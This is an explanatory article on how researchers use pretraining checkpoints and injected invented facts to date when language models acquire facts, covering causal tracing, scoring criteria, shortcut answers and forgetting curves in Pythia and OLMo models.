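# Tracking when language models acquire facts during pretraining, and what this shows about where the facts are stored

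## What does it mean to watch a language model learn a fact?

A language model is a neural network that gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of what a model can recall about the world comes from pretraining, the long first phase of training. During pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable.

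Nothing in this process marks a sentence as a fact. "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" is one more string of tokens to predict, in a batch that may also contain computer code and forum posts. Yet by the end of pretraining, a good model will complete "Canada has the capital city of" with "Ottawa". Researchers cannot tell from the finished model when it became able to do this or what changed inside it beforehand. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) notes that they often have only the final weights, without the data, code or intermediate versions behind them.

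Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points during training. With a series of checkpoints from one run, a researcher can give the model the same prompt at many stages of training.

To track learning, researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) uses the example (Canada, has_capital, Ottawa). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and recall is measured by whether the model produces the object or by the probability it gives the object. Measuring recall at every checkpoint gives a curve, and the acquisition date is the first checkpoint at which recall meets a stated criterion, such as "Ottawa" being the most probable next token. At its simplest, watching a model learn a fact means drawing this curve and comparing it with records of what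 the model had been trained on by each checkpoint and what its internals looked like at that point.

### The Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators released Pythia, the first widely used series of models built for such work (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It has two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Every model processed about 300 billion tokens, at 2,097,152 tokens per training step. The developers saved each model at the start and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. They added ten checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, when a model changes fastest, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

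When training data is public and its order is known, researchers can count a fact's exposures, meaning its appearances in the training text, and tell when each one occurred. All Pythia models trained on the same version of the data read the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI supplies tools that reconstruct the exact contents of each batch. A researcher can therefore find out how often Canada and Ottawa had appeared together by step 20,000, as well as by the end of training. Counts for the whole corpus can be misleading even for the end of training, because the models don't read the corpus exactly once. The standard Pile holds 334 billion tokens, so a model that stops at 300 billion never sees some of it. The version without duplicates holds only 207 billion, so models trained on it go through the text about one and a half times. When Biderman and colleagues compared accuracy on trivia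 questions with how often the people and things in the questions appeared, they counted those appearances separately in the data each checkpoint had seen.

When the order of the training data is known, researchers can also rerun part of the training with a controlled change. Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, using the same text in the same order but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Any difference from the original model could then be attributed to the pronouns. Researchers can make similar changes to test how models learn facts, by adding the facts to the training text, a method known as injection. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes a Korean-led team that restarted OLMo models from early, middle and late checkpoints and added invented information to the batches, leaving the rest of each batch unchanged.

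*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) presents the original release of Ai2's OLMo series, which had a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.46 trillion. The tokens came from an open dataset called Dolma, and each training step used roughly 4 million of them. Ai2 published hundreds of checkpoints and the material needed to reconstruct the order and content of every batch. For a later version of OLMo-7B, Hakimi and colleagues report a checkpoint every 500 steps (about 2 billion tokens) up to step 161,000, then every 1,000 steps until the run ends at step 651,581, after 2.73 trillion tokens.

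These intervals limit how precisely anyone can tell when a model learned a fact. If the model fails on Canada at one checkpoint and succeeds at the next, the change happened somewhere in the 2 billion tokens between them, and a capital city may come up many times in that much text. The model could also have learned the answer, forgotten it and learned it again in that interval, and neither checkpoint would show this. Studies usually use wider gaps than the saved checkpoints allow, because testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Hakimi and colleagues used 40 checkpoints spaced 5,000 steps apart, plus the final model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) used 97 checkpoints from the main pretraining stage of a 32-billion-parameter model, spaced about 7,000 steps apart, which is nearly 60 billion tokens at that model's batch size.

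Comparisons between models need to be in tokens rather than steps, because the number of tokens per step varies between models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) matches checkpoints of two models from Ai2's Olmo 3 series by the number of tokens they were trained on. The smaller model reaches 8.4 billion tokens at step 2,000, and the larger reaches it at step 1,000. Pythia takes about 4,000 steps to reach the same number.

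### Newer open series

Ai2 has since extended the series twice. Its *OLMo 2* page lists models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5 or 6 trillion tokens. There is also a 1-billion-parameter model with a separate set of early checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of these, one every 1,000 steps over the first 76 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 released all of that model's intermediate checkpoints and the actual tokens used in training.

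Olmo 3 is trained in stages. General pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens is followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering about general knowledge, and then by a stage that accustoms the model to long documents. If recall of a fact improves at a stage boundary, the change of data is an obvious possible cause, but it can be missed when recall is plotted as a single curve across all the stages.

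Several more open releases appeared in the autumn of 2026. The research institute IFM published six models under the name K2 Horizon on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The largest has 375 billion parameters, far more than any model in Pythia or OLMo. Four of the six share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens (Xing, 2026, *K2-Horizon*), which should make it easier to compare sizes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model family released with open data and its "major" intermediate checkpoints, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) provides checkpoints from every major training stage. The spacing of checkpoints within pretraining matters more for dating facts than the number of stages covered, so even a fully open release can be of little use for this.

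The closest successor to Pythia is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models, and notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Series | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion, eight sizes | about 300 billion | 154 per model, mostly every 1,000 steps |
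| OLMo (2024) | 1 and 7 billion | 2 to 2.7 trillion | hundreds; for one 7B version every 500 steps, later every 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | all intermediate checkpoints, all stages |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion, five sizes | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion | 1,707 in total, mostly every 1,000 steps |

Unlike the older series, Olmicro uses full attention in only 20% of its layers. The next part of this account relies on that mechanism. The other 80% are recurrent layers, which pass a running summary along the text. Because of this difference, findings about where Pythia or OLMo store facts may not transfer to Olmicro.

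For now, most published work uses the older models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on 91 simple and composite tasks, such as naming a country's capital, across nine models from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the LLM360 project. They chose these models because their checkpoints were saved relatively often.

### How a trained model recalls a fact

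Pythia and OLMo are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token position in the text and updates it layer by layer. In the usual design each layer makes two additions:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which move information from one position to another. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes one position at a time. The model computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position after the last layer.

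Information travels only forwards through the text, so when the model processes "Canada" in "Canada has the capital city of", nothing yet indicates that the capital will be needed. On the standard account, feed-forward layers at the position of "Canada" add a range of information the model associates with the country. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant piece to the last position, where the model has to produce "Ottawa".

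Much of the evidence for the feed-forward part comes from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The procedure runs the model three times on one prompt. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers store all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, which obscures that the prompt is about Canada and lowers the probability of "Ottawa". The third run starts with the same noise, but the researchers restore the hidden state from the clean run at one position and layer, then let the computation continue from there.

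Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ for its probability once state $h$ is back in place. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose the model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.70 in the clean run, 0.05 after corruption and 0.40 after one state is repaired. The total effect is 0.65 and the indirect effect of that state is 0.35, so repairing it recovers more than half of the probability lost to the noise.

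Meng and colleagues averaged such measurements over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. States near the output, at the last token of the prompt, had large indirect effects, as expected. They also found an unexpected early site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where one state had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions there produced an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

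The restored state might only identify the country for the rest of the network, with the recall happening elsewhere. To check, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while holding the feed-forward layers at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, whereas restoring higher states kept most of its effect. Blocking attention in the same way produced no such contrast. Some feed-forward computation between the low and higher layers must therefore happen before the state is useful for answering. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output memorised properties of it, which attention in high layers copies to the last token. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any given fact.

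Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information reaches the last position, where the model predicts the answer. They blocked that position from attending to chosen earlier positions, across a window of several layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The model thus appears to enrich its representation of the subject first, then pass the relation to the last position, and finally use the relation there to extract the answer.

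To examine the enrichment step, they translated the hidden state at the subject's last token into the 50 vocabulary items that scored highest. By the upper layers, nearly half of these were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Most of this enrichment came from the early feed-forward layers, which are lower in the network than the middle layers Meng's team had emphasised. The extraction step fits the standard account less well. Attention heads carried it out in about 70% of predictions, and these heads often encoded links between particular subjects and their attributes in their own weights. This suggests that attention heads store some facts as well as moving facts held in the feed-forward layers, so the standard account's division of labour is only approximate.

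### Active, necessary, storing

Both teams studied finished models. A checkpoint study tracks a measurement of this kind through training, using it as an internal signature of a mechanism for recalling facts. The signature may support any of three claims, which discussions of "where the fact is" often treat as one.

A component is *active* during recall if it contributes to the computation that leads to the answer. Observation is enough to establish this. Causal tracing on 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so Hakimi and colleagues instead used a method that works backwards from the output and keeps every connection whose contribution passes a threshold. This method finds active components, and many of those it finds for "Ottawa" will be active because they handle English grammar, or place names in general.

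A component is *necessary* if recall fails without it. Testing this requires an intervention, such as blocking attention, as Geva and colleagues did. But recall can depend on components that store nothing about Canada. For example, an attention head might move the name of the capital to the end of the prompt for every country. Removing it would stop the model from recalling Ottawa, Nairobi and Lima, even though the head stored none of them. Recall can also survive the removal of a component that did store the fact, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate.

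A component *stores* the fact if its weights hold the information that distinguishes Ottawa from Toronto as the answer for Canada. Causal tracing shows only that a hidden state, a temporary product of one run, is enough to restore much of the answer when noise is added to the input. Meng and colleagues therefore followed their tracing with a separate experiment on weights. They altered one matrix in one middle feed-forward layer so that the model would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, then tested whether the change carried over to rephrased prompts while other facts stayed intact. The edits worked well, though later research found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

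Suppose that between the checkpoints at 50 and 100 billion tokens, the probability of "Ottawa" climbs from 0.02 to 0.70, and the indirect effect of the middle feed-forward layers at "Canada" climbs too. We can call this co-emergence, meaning that recall and an internal signature appear together. Training may have written the fact into those layers during that period, or the layers might instead have become better at representing countries in general, while the weights specific to Ottawa changed somewhere else. A low indirect effect at the earlier checkpoint is also hardly informative, because the formula measures how much probability a restored state brings back, and the model gives "Ottawa" almost none even in the clean run. What, then, does co-emergence show about where the fact is stored?

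## How can one tell whether a model knows a fact at a given checkpoint?

To claim that recall and an internal signature appeared together, a researcher needs to know when each appeared. The date assigned to recall depends heavily on how the researcher scores the model's answers. A checkpoint can also give the right answer without having learned the fact.

### Scoring an answer

Given the prompt "Canada has the capital city of", a checkpoint ranks every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, by probability. Top-1 accuracy counts the fact as recalled if "Ottawa" ranks first. Top-10 accuracy counts it if "Ottawa" ranks in the top ten, so a model also passes if it has narrowed the answer to Canadian cities but still ranks "Toronto" first. For a single fact, both scores are either yes or no.

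Log probability keeps the number behind the ranking. Many studies report it as surprisal:

$$S = -\log_2 P(o \mid s, r)$$

Here $o$ is the object, $s$ the subject and $r$ the relation. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so lower surprisal means better recall. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tracked a million tokens of unseen text across five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model. They preferred surprisal to raw probability because most probabilities are tiny when there are 50,000 possible next tokens, and surprisal still distinguishes a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

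A model's answer can depend on how the prompt is worded. A model that completes "Canada has the capital city of" but fails on "The capital of Canada is" may have learned little more than a phrase, so careful studies use several paraphrases and require some agreement between the answers. Some go further. The OLMo injection study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), uses separate probes for memorisation, meaning and composition.

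Researchers also need to compare the model with a baseline that uses only how common each answer is. If 30 of 100 people in a test set were born in London, a model that answers "London" every time scores 30% without having learned anything about any of them. Real models go through a similar stage. Chang and colleagues found that their models' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies at around step 1,000. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that learning curves for words tend to level off for a while at the surprisal that word frequency alone predicts.

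An early rise in the probability of "Ottawa" may only mean that the model has learned how often the word occurs. Researchers can check this by putting other countries in the same prompt. If "Ottawa" has a probability of 0.008 when the prompt names Canada and 0.006 when it names Kenya, naming Canada instead of Kenya raises the word's log probability by just 0.4 bits. In experiments on invented biographies, researchers set the frequency of each answer, so they can calculate the baseline exactly.

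### One curve, several dates

The table shows an invented learning curve for the Canadian capital.

| Tokens processed (billions) | Probability of "Ottawa" | Rank | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001 | 900 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 85 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 22 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 6 | 5.1 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 160 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 320 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.8 |

The model acquires the fact at 40 billion tokens by the top-10 criterion, at 160 billion by top-1, and at 320 billion if the researcher requires a probability above one half. The choice among these criteria can therefore change the acquisition date by a factor of eight. A Pythia model on this curve would never meet the strictest criterion, because its training stops at about 300 billion tokens.

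The choice of criterion can even change whether an internal signature appears before or after recall. If the signature appeared at 100 billion tokens, it would come after recall by the top-10 criterion but before recall by the other two.

The top-1 date also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. At 80 billion tokens, "Ottawa" has a probability of 0.12, but one other word, say "Toronto", still ranks higher. If the model had spread that word's probability over several cities, "Ottawa" would have ranked first with the same 0.12, and the top-1 date would have been 80 billion tokens instead of 160 billion.

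Chang and colleagues use a relative criterion, the age of acquisition. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had adapted the idea from research on children, where it is usually the age at which half of them produce a word. Chang and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the surprisals and find where it has fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a surprisal of 15.6 bits, so the halfway mark in the invented example is 8.2 bits. The model passes it by 20 billion tokens, when "Ottawa" ranks 22nd. This method works well for comparing how fast curves fall, but it also assigns a date to facts that the model never learns to produce.

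### Jumps and lucky checkpoints

In the table, surprisal falls by roughly one to three bits per row, while top-1 accuracy goes from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring rows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mechanism in its simplest form. Let an underlying score rise smoothly with scale $s$, which here can stand for the amount of training:

$$z_s = a \log s + b$$

The test reports only whether the score has passed a threshold $\tau$:

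$$A_s = \mathbf{1}\{z_s > \tau\}$$

$A_s$ is 0 when the score $z_s$ is at or below a threshold and 1 when it is above, so it jumps even if $z_s$ rises gradually. For top-1 accuracy, the threshold is the highest score among the other candidate answers. Accuracy over many facts is the share whose scores are above their thresholds, so it jumps only if many facts cross at about the same time.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this kind of scoring could explain reports of abilities appearing suddenly in larger models, a view that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses as the "mirage" hypothesis. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) measured the size of the effect during training, using small transformers trained on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Log probability passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier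 than accuracy passed 50%. When log probability passed its midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. Billa concluded that accuracy gives the better date, since a model at that level can't yet do the task. This is less obvious for facts, because a researcher asking when the weights first held something specific about Canada's capital wants to detect even a small rise in probability above the baseline.

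Some jumps still appear when a continuous measure replaces accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on MMLU by the probability of the correct choice and still found a tipping point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a continuous measure and found clusters of models that accuracy had hidden. Averages can also hide jumps, so researchers interested in single facts need a separate curve for each fact. Chang and colleagues saw sudden rises and falls in the surprisal of individual tokens, often at similar points in all five runs, while the loss over the whole corpus fell smoothly.

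Individual curves are noisy, which makes it unreliable to date a fact's acquisition by the first correct answer. Even scores averaged over a whole benchmark fluctuate. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points in the last 30 checkpoints. For a single fact, suppose a model that doesn't know the answer still answers correctly by luck at 5% of checkpoints. Over 40 independent checkpoints, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%, so most unknown facts would receive an acquisition date. Requiring three correct answers in a row lowers the chance to about half a percent. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so real figures will be less extreme, but the bias towards early dates remains. Billa requires three consecutive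 checkpoints above the threshold for this kind of reason, and Heineman and colleagues found that averaging over checkpoints made results more reliable.

### Recognising an answer before producing it

A model that fails to produce "Ottawa" may still accept it when asked whether Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and reject Toronto. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked the two abilities separately. They invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each. They then trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), at two sizes each, on these sentences alone. After every pass through the data they asked the models to supply the answer and, separately, to judge a right and a wrong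 candidate. Their verification score weights the two judgements equally:

$$U_V = \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right answer}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{no} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

A model that always answers "yes" scores one half.

In every family and at both sizes, verification improved before generation. For a time, models could judge answers well above chance but almost never generated correct ones. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss showed no sign of the gap while it lasted.

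Verification also lasted better when Davidson and colleagues went on to train the models on unrelated facts. Generation collapsed, while verification declined gradually and levelled off well above it. A researcher who tested only generation would conclude that the model had lost the fact, even though it could still tell the right answer from a wrong one.

Part of the difference must come from the tests. To produce the name, a model has to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary, whereas to judge it, the model only has to choose between two replies, so a weaker trace of the fact may be enough. The gap between the top-10 and top-1 dates is similar in this respect. Verification can also overstate what a model knows. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

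These experiments used fine-tuning (further training of finished models), not pretraining. Davidson and colleagues say that a direct test at pretraining scale remains to be done. Such a test would be awkward to run on ordinary checkpoints because the models in these experiments reasoned before answering, which a half-trained model can't do reliably, and because yes/no questions give unstable results at that stage. Ettinger and colleagues dropped yes/no benchmarks from the tests they used to develop Olmo 3 because models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

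### Right answers without recall

Besides missing knowledge, a test can credit a model with knowledge it doesn't have. A model may answer that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it has learned this about her, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built test sets that separate exact recall from heuristics (shortcuts based on surface cues), guesswork and ordinary text continuation.

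They treat an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. An answer that appears for only one paraphrase counts as a guess. They then look for three kinds of shortcut:

- The answer overlaps with the subject's name, as when a model completes a sentence about the invented city of Limanaga with "Lim".
- The name alone suggests the answer. To find out, they ask the model in which country the name is common.
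- The wording of the prompt suggests the answer. Here they replace the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and see whether the answer still ranks high.

For exact recall, they also require a correct answer and a subject with enough Wikipedia page views that the model could plausibly have memorised the fact.

Consistent answers across paraphrases are weak evidence that a model recalls a fact, because a model that guesses from the name can give the same answer when the rest of the sentence changes. Saynova and colleagues used prompts about invented people and places, which no model could have learned about. In many cases, GPT-2 XL still gave the same answer to at least five paraphrases, such as Japanese citizenship for an invented Hirashima Hideyoshi.

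They also checked the pool of 1,209 statements used for Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. For 510 of them, the model could have used a shortcut: the prompt's wording in 335 cases, the name in 155 and both in 20. The filters show only that a shortcut was available, so the model may still have known some of those 510 facts. But the filters also miss some shortcuts, and this set had only one prompt per fact, which left no way to identify guesses.

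The distinction between recall, heuristics and guesses also matters for internal measurements. When Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on each group separately, only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. A mixture with about a third of each group still produced the overall pattern that Meng's team had found, although two-thirds of the items didn't show it on their own. In a checkpoint study, the mixture probably shifts from guesses to recall over time, so the average peak could grow simply because more of the test items have become cases of recall.

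Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed such a change through training. Their models had to compare two entities, for example by saying whether France or Brazil has the larger area. France is the wrong answer, but it appears far more often in the training data. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from how often each country had appeared so far, its position in the prompt, and its true area. They then removed each feature in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. A larger drop in accuracy meant that the feature explained more of the language model's behaviour.

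Small models trained partly on example comparisons first chose between countries by how often the training text mentioned them, then by position (always the first country named, or always the last), and finally by the true values. The last phase appeared only when the training data contained enough examples. Chan and colleagues weakened the frequency phase by choosing text that mentioned all countries about equally often, which is good evidence that uneven mentions cause it.

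The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models trained on natural text alone. At the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value. Picking the more frequent entity is usually wrong in those 9 versions, so the early behaviour is hard to interpret as partial knowledge. On country area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to follow the true values at about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model at about 1 trillion, while the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did.

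A simple accuracy threshold can be badly wrong about whether and when a model learns a task. If acquisition were dated by the first checkpoint above 65%, the 1-billion-parameter model would qualify at 5 billion tokens, with 66.7%, although it never learns the task and scores 60.9% after 4 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model, which does learn the task, would qualify only at 84 billion tokens. The shortcut works early in training because larger countries tend to appear more often in text, and accuracy then drops when the model switches to a less useful shortcut.

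Comparing areas is harder than naming a capital because the model has to retrieve two values and compare them, so these phases may not occur in simple recall. The study's method would still apply, though. Researchers could record the answer a shortcut predicts for each item, then test at each checkpoint whether the model's answers follow the shortcut or the fact.

### What early checkpoints cannot show

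Some changes happen too early for the published checkpoints to capture. Chan and colleagues suspected that the frequency phase had begun before the first checkpoint they could download, so they repeated the first 1,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training and tested the model every 200 steps. Frequency was already the best predictor at step 200 in seven of nine tasks. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used a special early-training series, but even that has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000. Pythia's extra checkpoints cover this period better.

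In their own runs, Chang and colleagues spaced checkpoints further apart as training went on, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. This spreads the checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale, but it makes late acquisition dates much less precise than early ones. If recall and an internal signature both first appear between the same two checkpoints, nobody can tell which came first.

Early checkpoints also fail for reasons unrelated to the fact. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens that Chang and colleagues' models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". A model in this state will not complete a sentence about Canada with a city, even if its weights store the fact.

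Question formats cause the same trouble much later in training. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways of posing a multiple-choice question. One lists the options with letters and scores the letter the model gives. The other puts each option in turn after the question and compares their probabilities, which is closer to what a model does in pretraining. To test the lettered format by itself, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that contain their own answers. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours, so the model only has to return the right letter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went from near chance to nearly 100% on these questions between steps 80,000 and 100,000. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that another Ai2 model's scores on lettered MMLU questions began to rise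 only at around 1 trillion tokens.

A control of this kind takes little work, and without it a failure at an early checkpoint is almost no evidence about whether the model knows the fact. If lettered multiple-choice questions were used to date facts in that OLMo run, a great many facts would appear to be learned within the same 20,000 steps, because that was when the model learned to answer with a letter.

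## What happens to a fact between one exposure and the next?

Published checkpoints are too far apart to show what a single exposure does, because the effect appears within a few steps and then starts to fade. To see it, researchers have to use injection and test the model after every step. Most later work on this question builds on the OLMo injection study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*

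### Injecting invented facts

The researchers needed facts that could not have been in any OLMo model's training data, so they had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They prepared 15 probes for each passage, or 1,800 overall. Each probe is a sentence without its last few words, and the score is the log probability the model assigns to the missing words. Five of the 15 repeat a sentence from the passage exactly (memorisation), five paraphrase it (semantic generalisation), and five require the model to combine several sentences (compositional generalisation).

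The team resumed training of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and the internal state of the training algorithm so the new run would closely resemble the original. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. Each step processed about 4.2 million tokens, so repeated exposures were about 420 million tokens apart. Training then continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary text.

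The effect of an exposure takes several steps to build up, because each weight update also carries over part of the previous ones. The researchers therefore looked for the highest log probability in the 50 steps after each exposure. Write $\ell(q;\theta_t)$ for the log probability of the answer to probe $q$ before update $t$, $t_i$ for the step of the $i$-th exposure, and $\hat{t}_i$ for the step at which the following peak occurs. *Effectivity* is the size of the jump:

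$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{\hat{t}_i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

*Retainability* is the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, $N$:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{\hat{t}_N + t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}{\ell(q;\theta_{\hat{t}_N}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_1})}$$

If the log probability is −10 before the first exposure, −7 at the peak after the tenth and −8.5 some time later, retainability at that later point is 0.5.

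The log probability of the answers jumped after each exposure and then fell while the model processed ordinary text. The jump was largest for exact sentences and smallest for probes that combined several sentences. Part of each gain remained at the next exposure, so the log probability rose over the ten exposures. The researchers concluded that models acquire facts by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades. They measured only the probability of the answers and didn't test when the model would start to produce them.

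The first exposure produced the largest jump, and later exposures produced jumps of roughly equal size. Jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, even when both started from the same learning rate. Results from the smaller model's earliest checkpoint were so erratic that the team could not fit a reliable rate of forgetting to most of them.

The team compared each probe's score only with its own earlier score, so some of the gain may have come from the model adapting to the style of GPT-4's invented encyclopedia articles. Testing the model on similar passages left out of training would have measured how much.

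### How long a gain lasts

When the researchers plotted retainability against the logarithm of the time since the peak, the points fell close to a straight line:

$$\Delta\mathcal{R} \approx -a \log_{10}\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

The decay constant $a$ is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the number of steps since the peak grows tenfold. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 and was usually lowest for the compositional probes.

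Extending the fitted line gives the point where the gain would reach zero. For exact sentences repeated ten times from the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the decay constant was 0.25 and the estimated zero point was 11.02 on a logarithmic scale of tokens. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it must be 10, because a natural logarithm would put the zero point at about 61,000 tokens. That is less than 2% of one batch, and much of the gain remained hundreds of batches later. The zero point is therefore $10^{11.02}$, or about 105 billion tokens. The table follows the fitted line to that point.

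| Steps since the peak | Tokens since the peak | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 million | 85% |
| 100 | 420 million | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 35% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% |

Retainability is measured from the last of ten exposures, so 105 billion tokens is the estimated time until the gain from all ten disappears. The gain from a single exposure might last for a different time. The estimate also extends far beyond the data, because the team measured forgetting for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, when the fitted line still has 30% of the gain left. Small changes in the line's slope greatly change where it reaches zero, and the estimates for this model range from 72 billion to 1.15 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, type of probe and wording.

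Whether the gain ever reaches zero also depends on the shape of the curve. The researchers describe the decay as a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is logarithmic decay. Under a true power law, the gain would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

"How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?" uses the zero point to explain why models are bad at rare facts. If a fact comes up so seldom that each gain disappears before the next exposure, the model can't accumulate enough probability to produce the answer, however long it trains. The paper calls the longest interval between exposures at which gains can still accumulate the *learnability threshold*. It also warns that the true threshold may differ from the experiment's zero points, and that it probably varies between facts, for example with the number of related or conflicting facts in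 the data.

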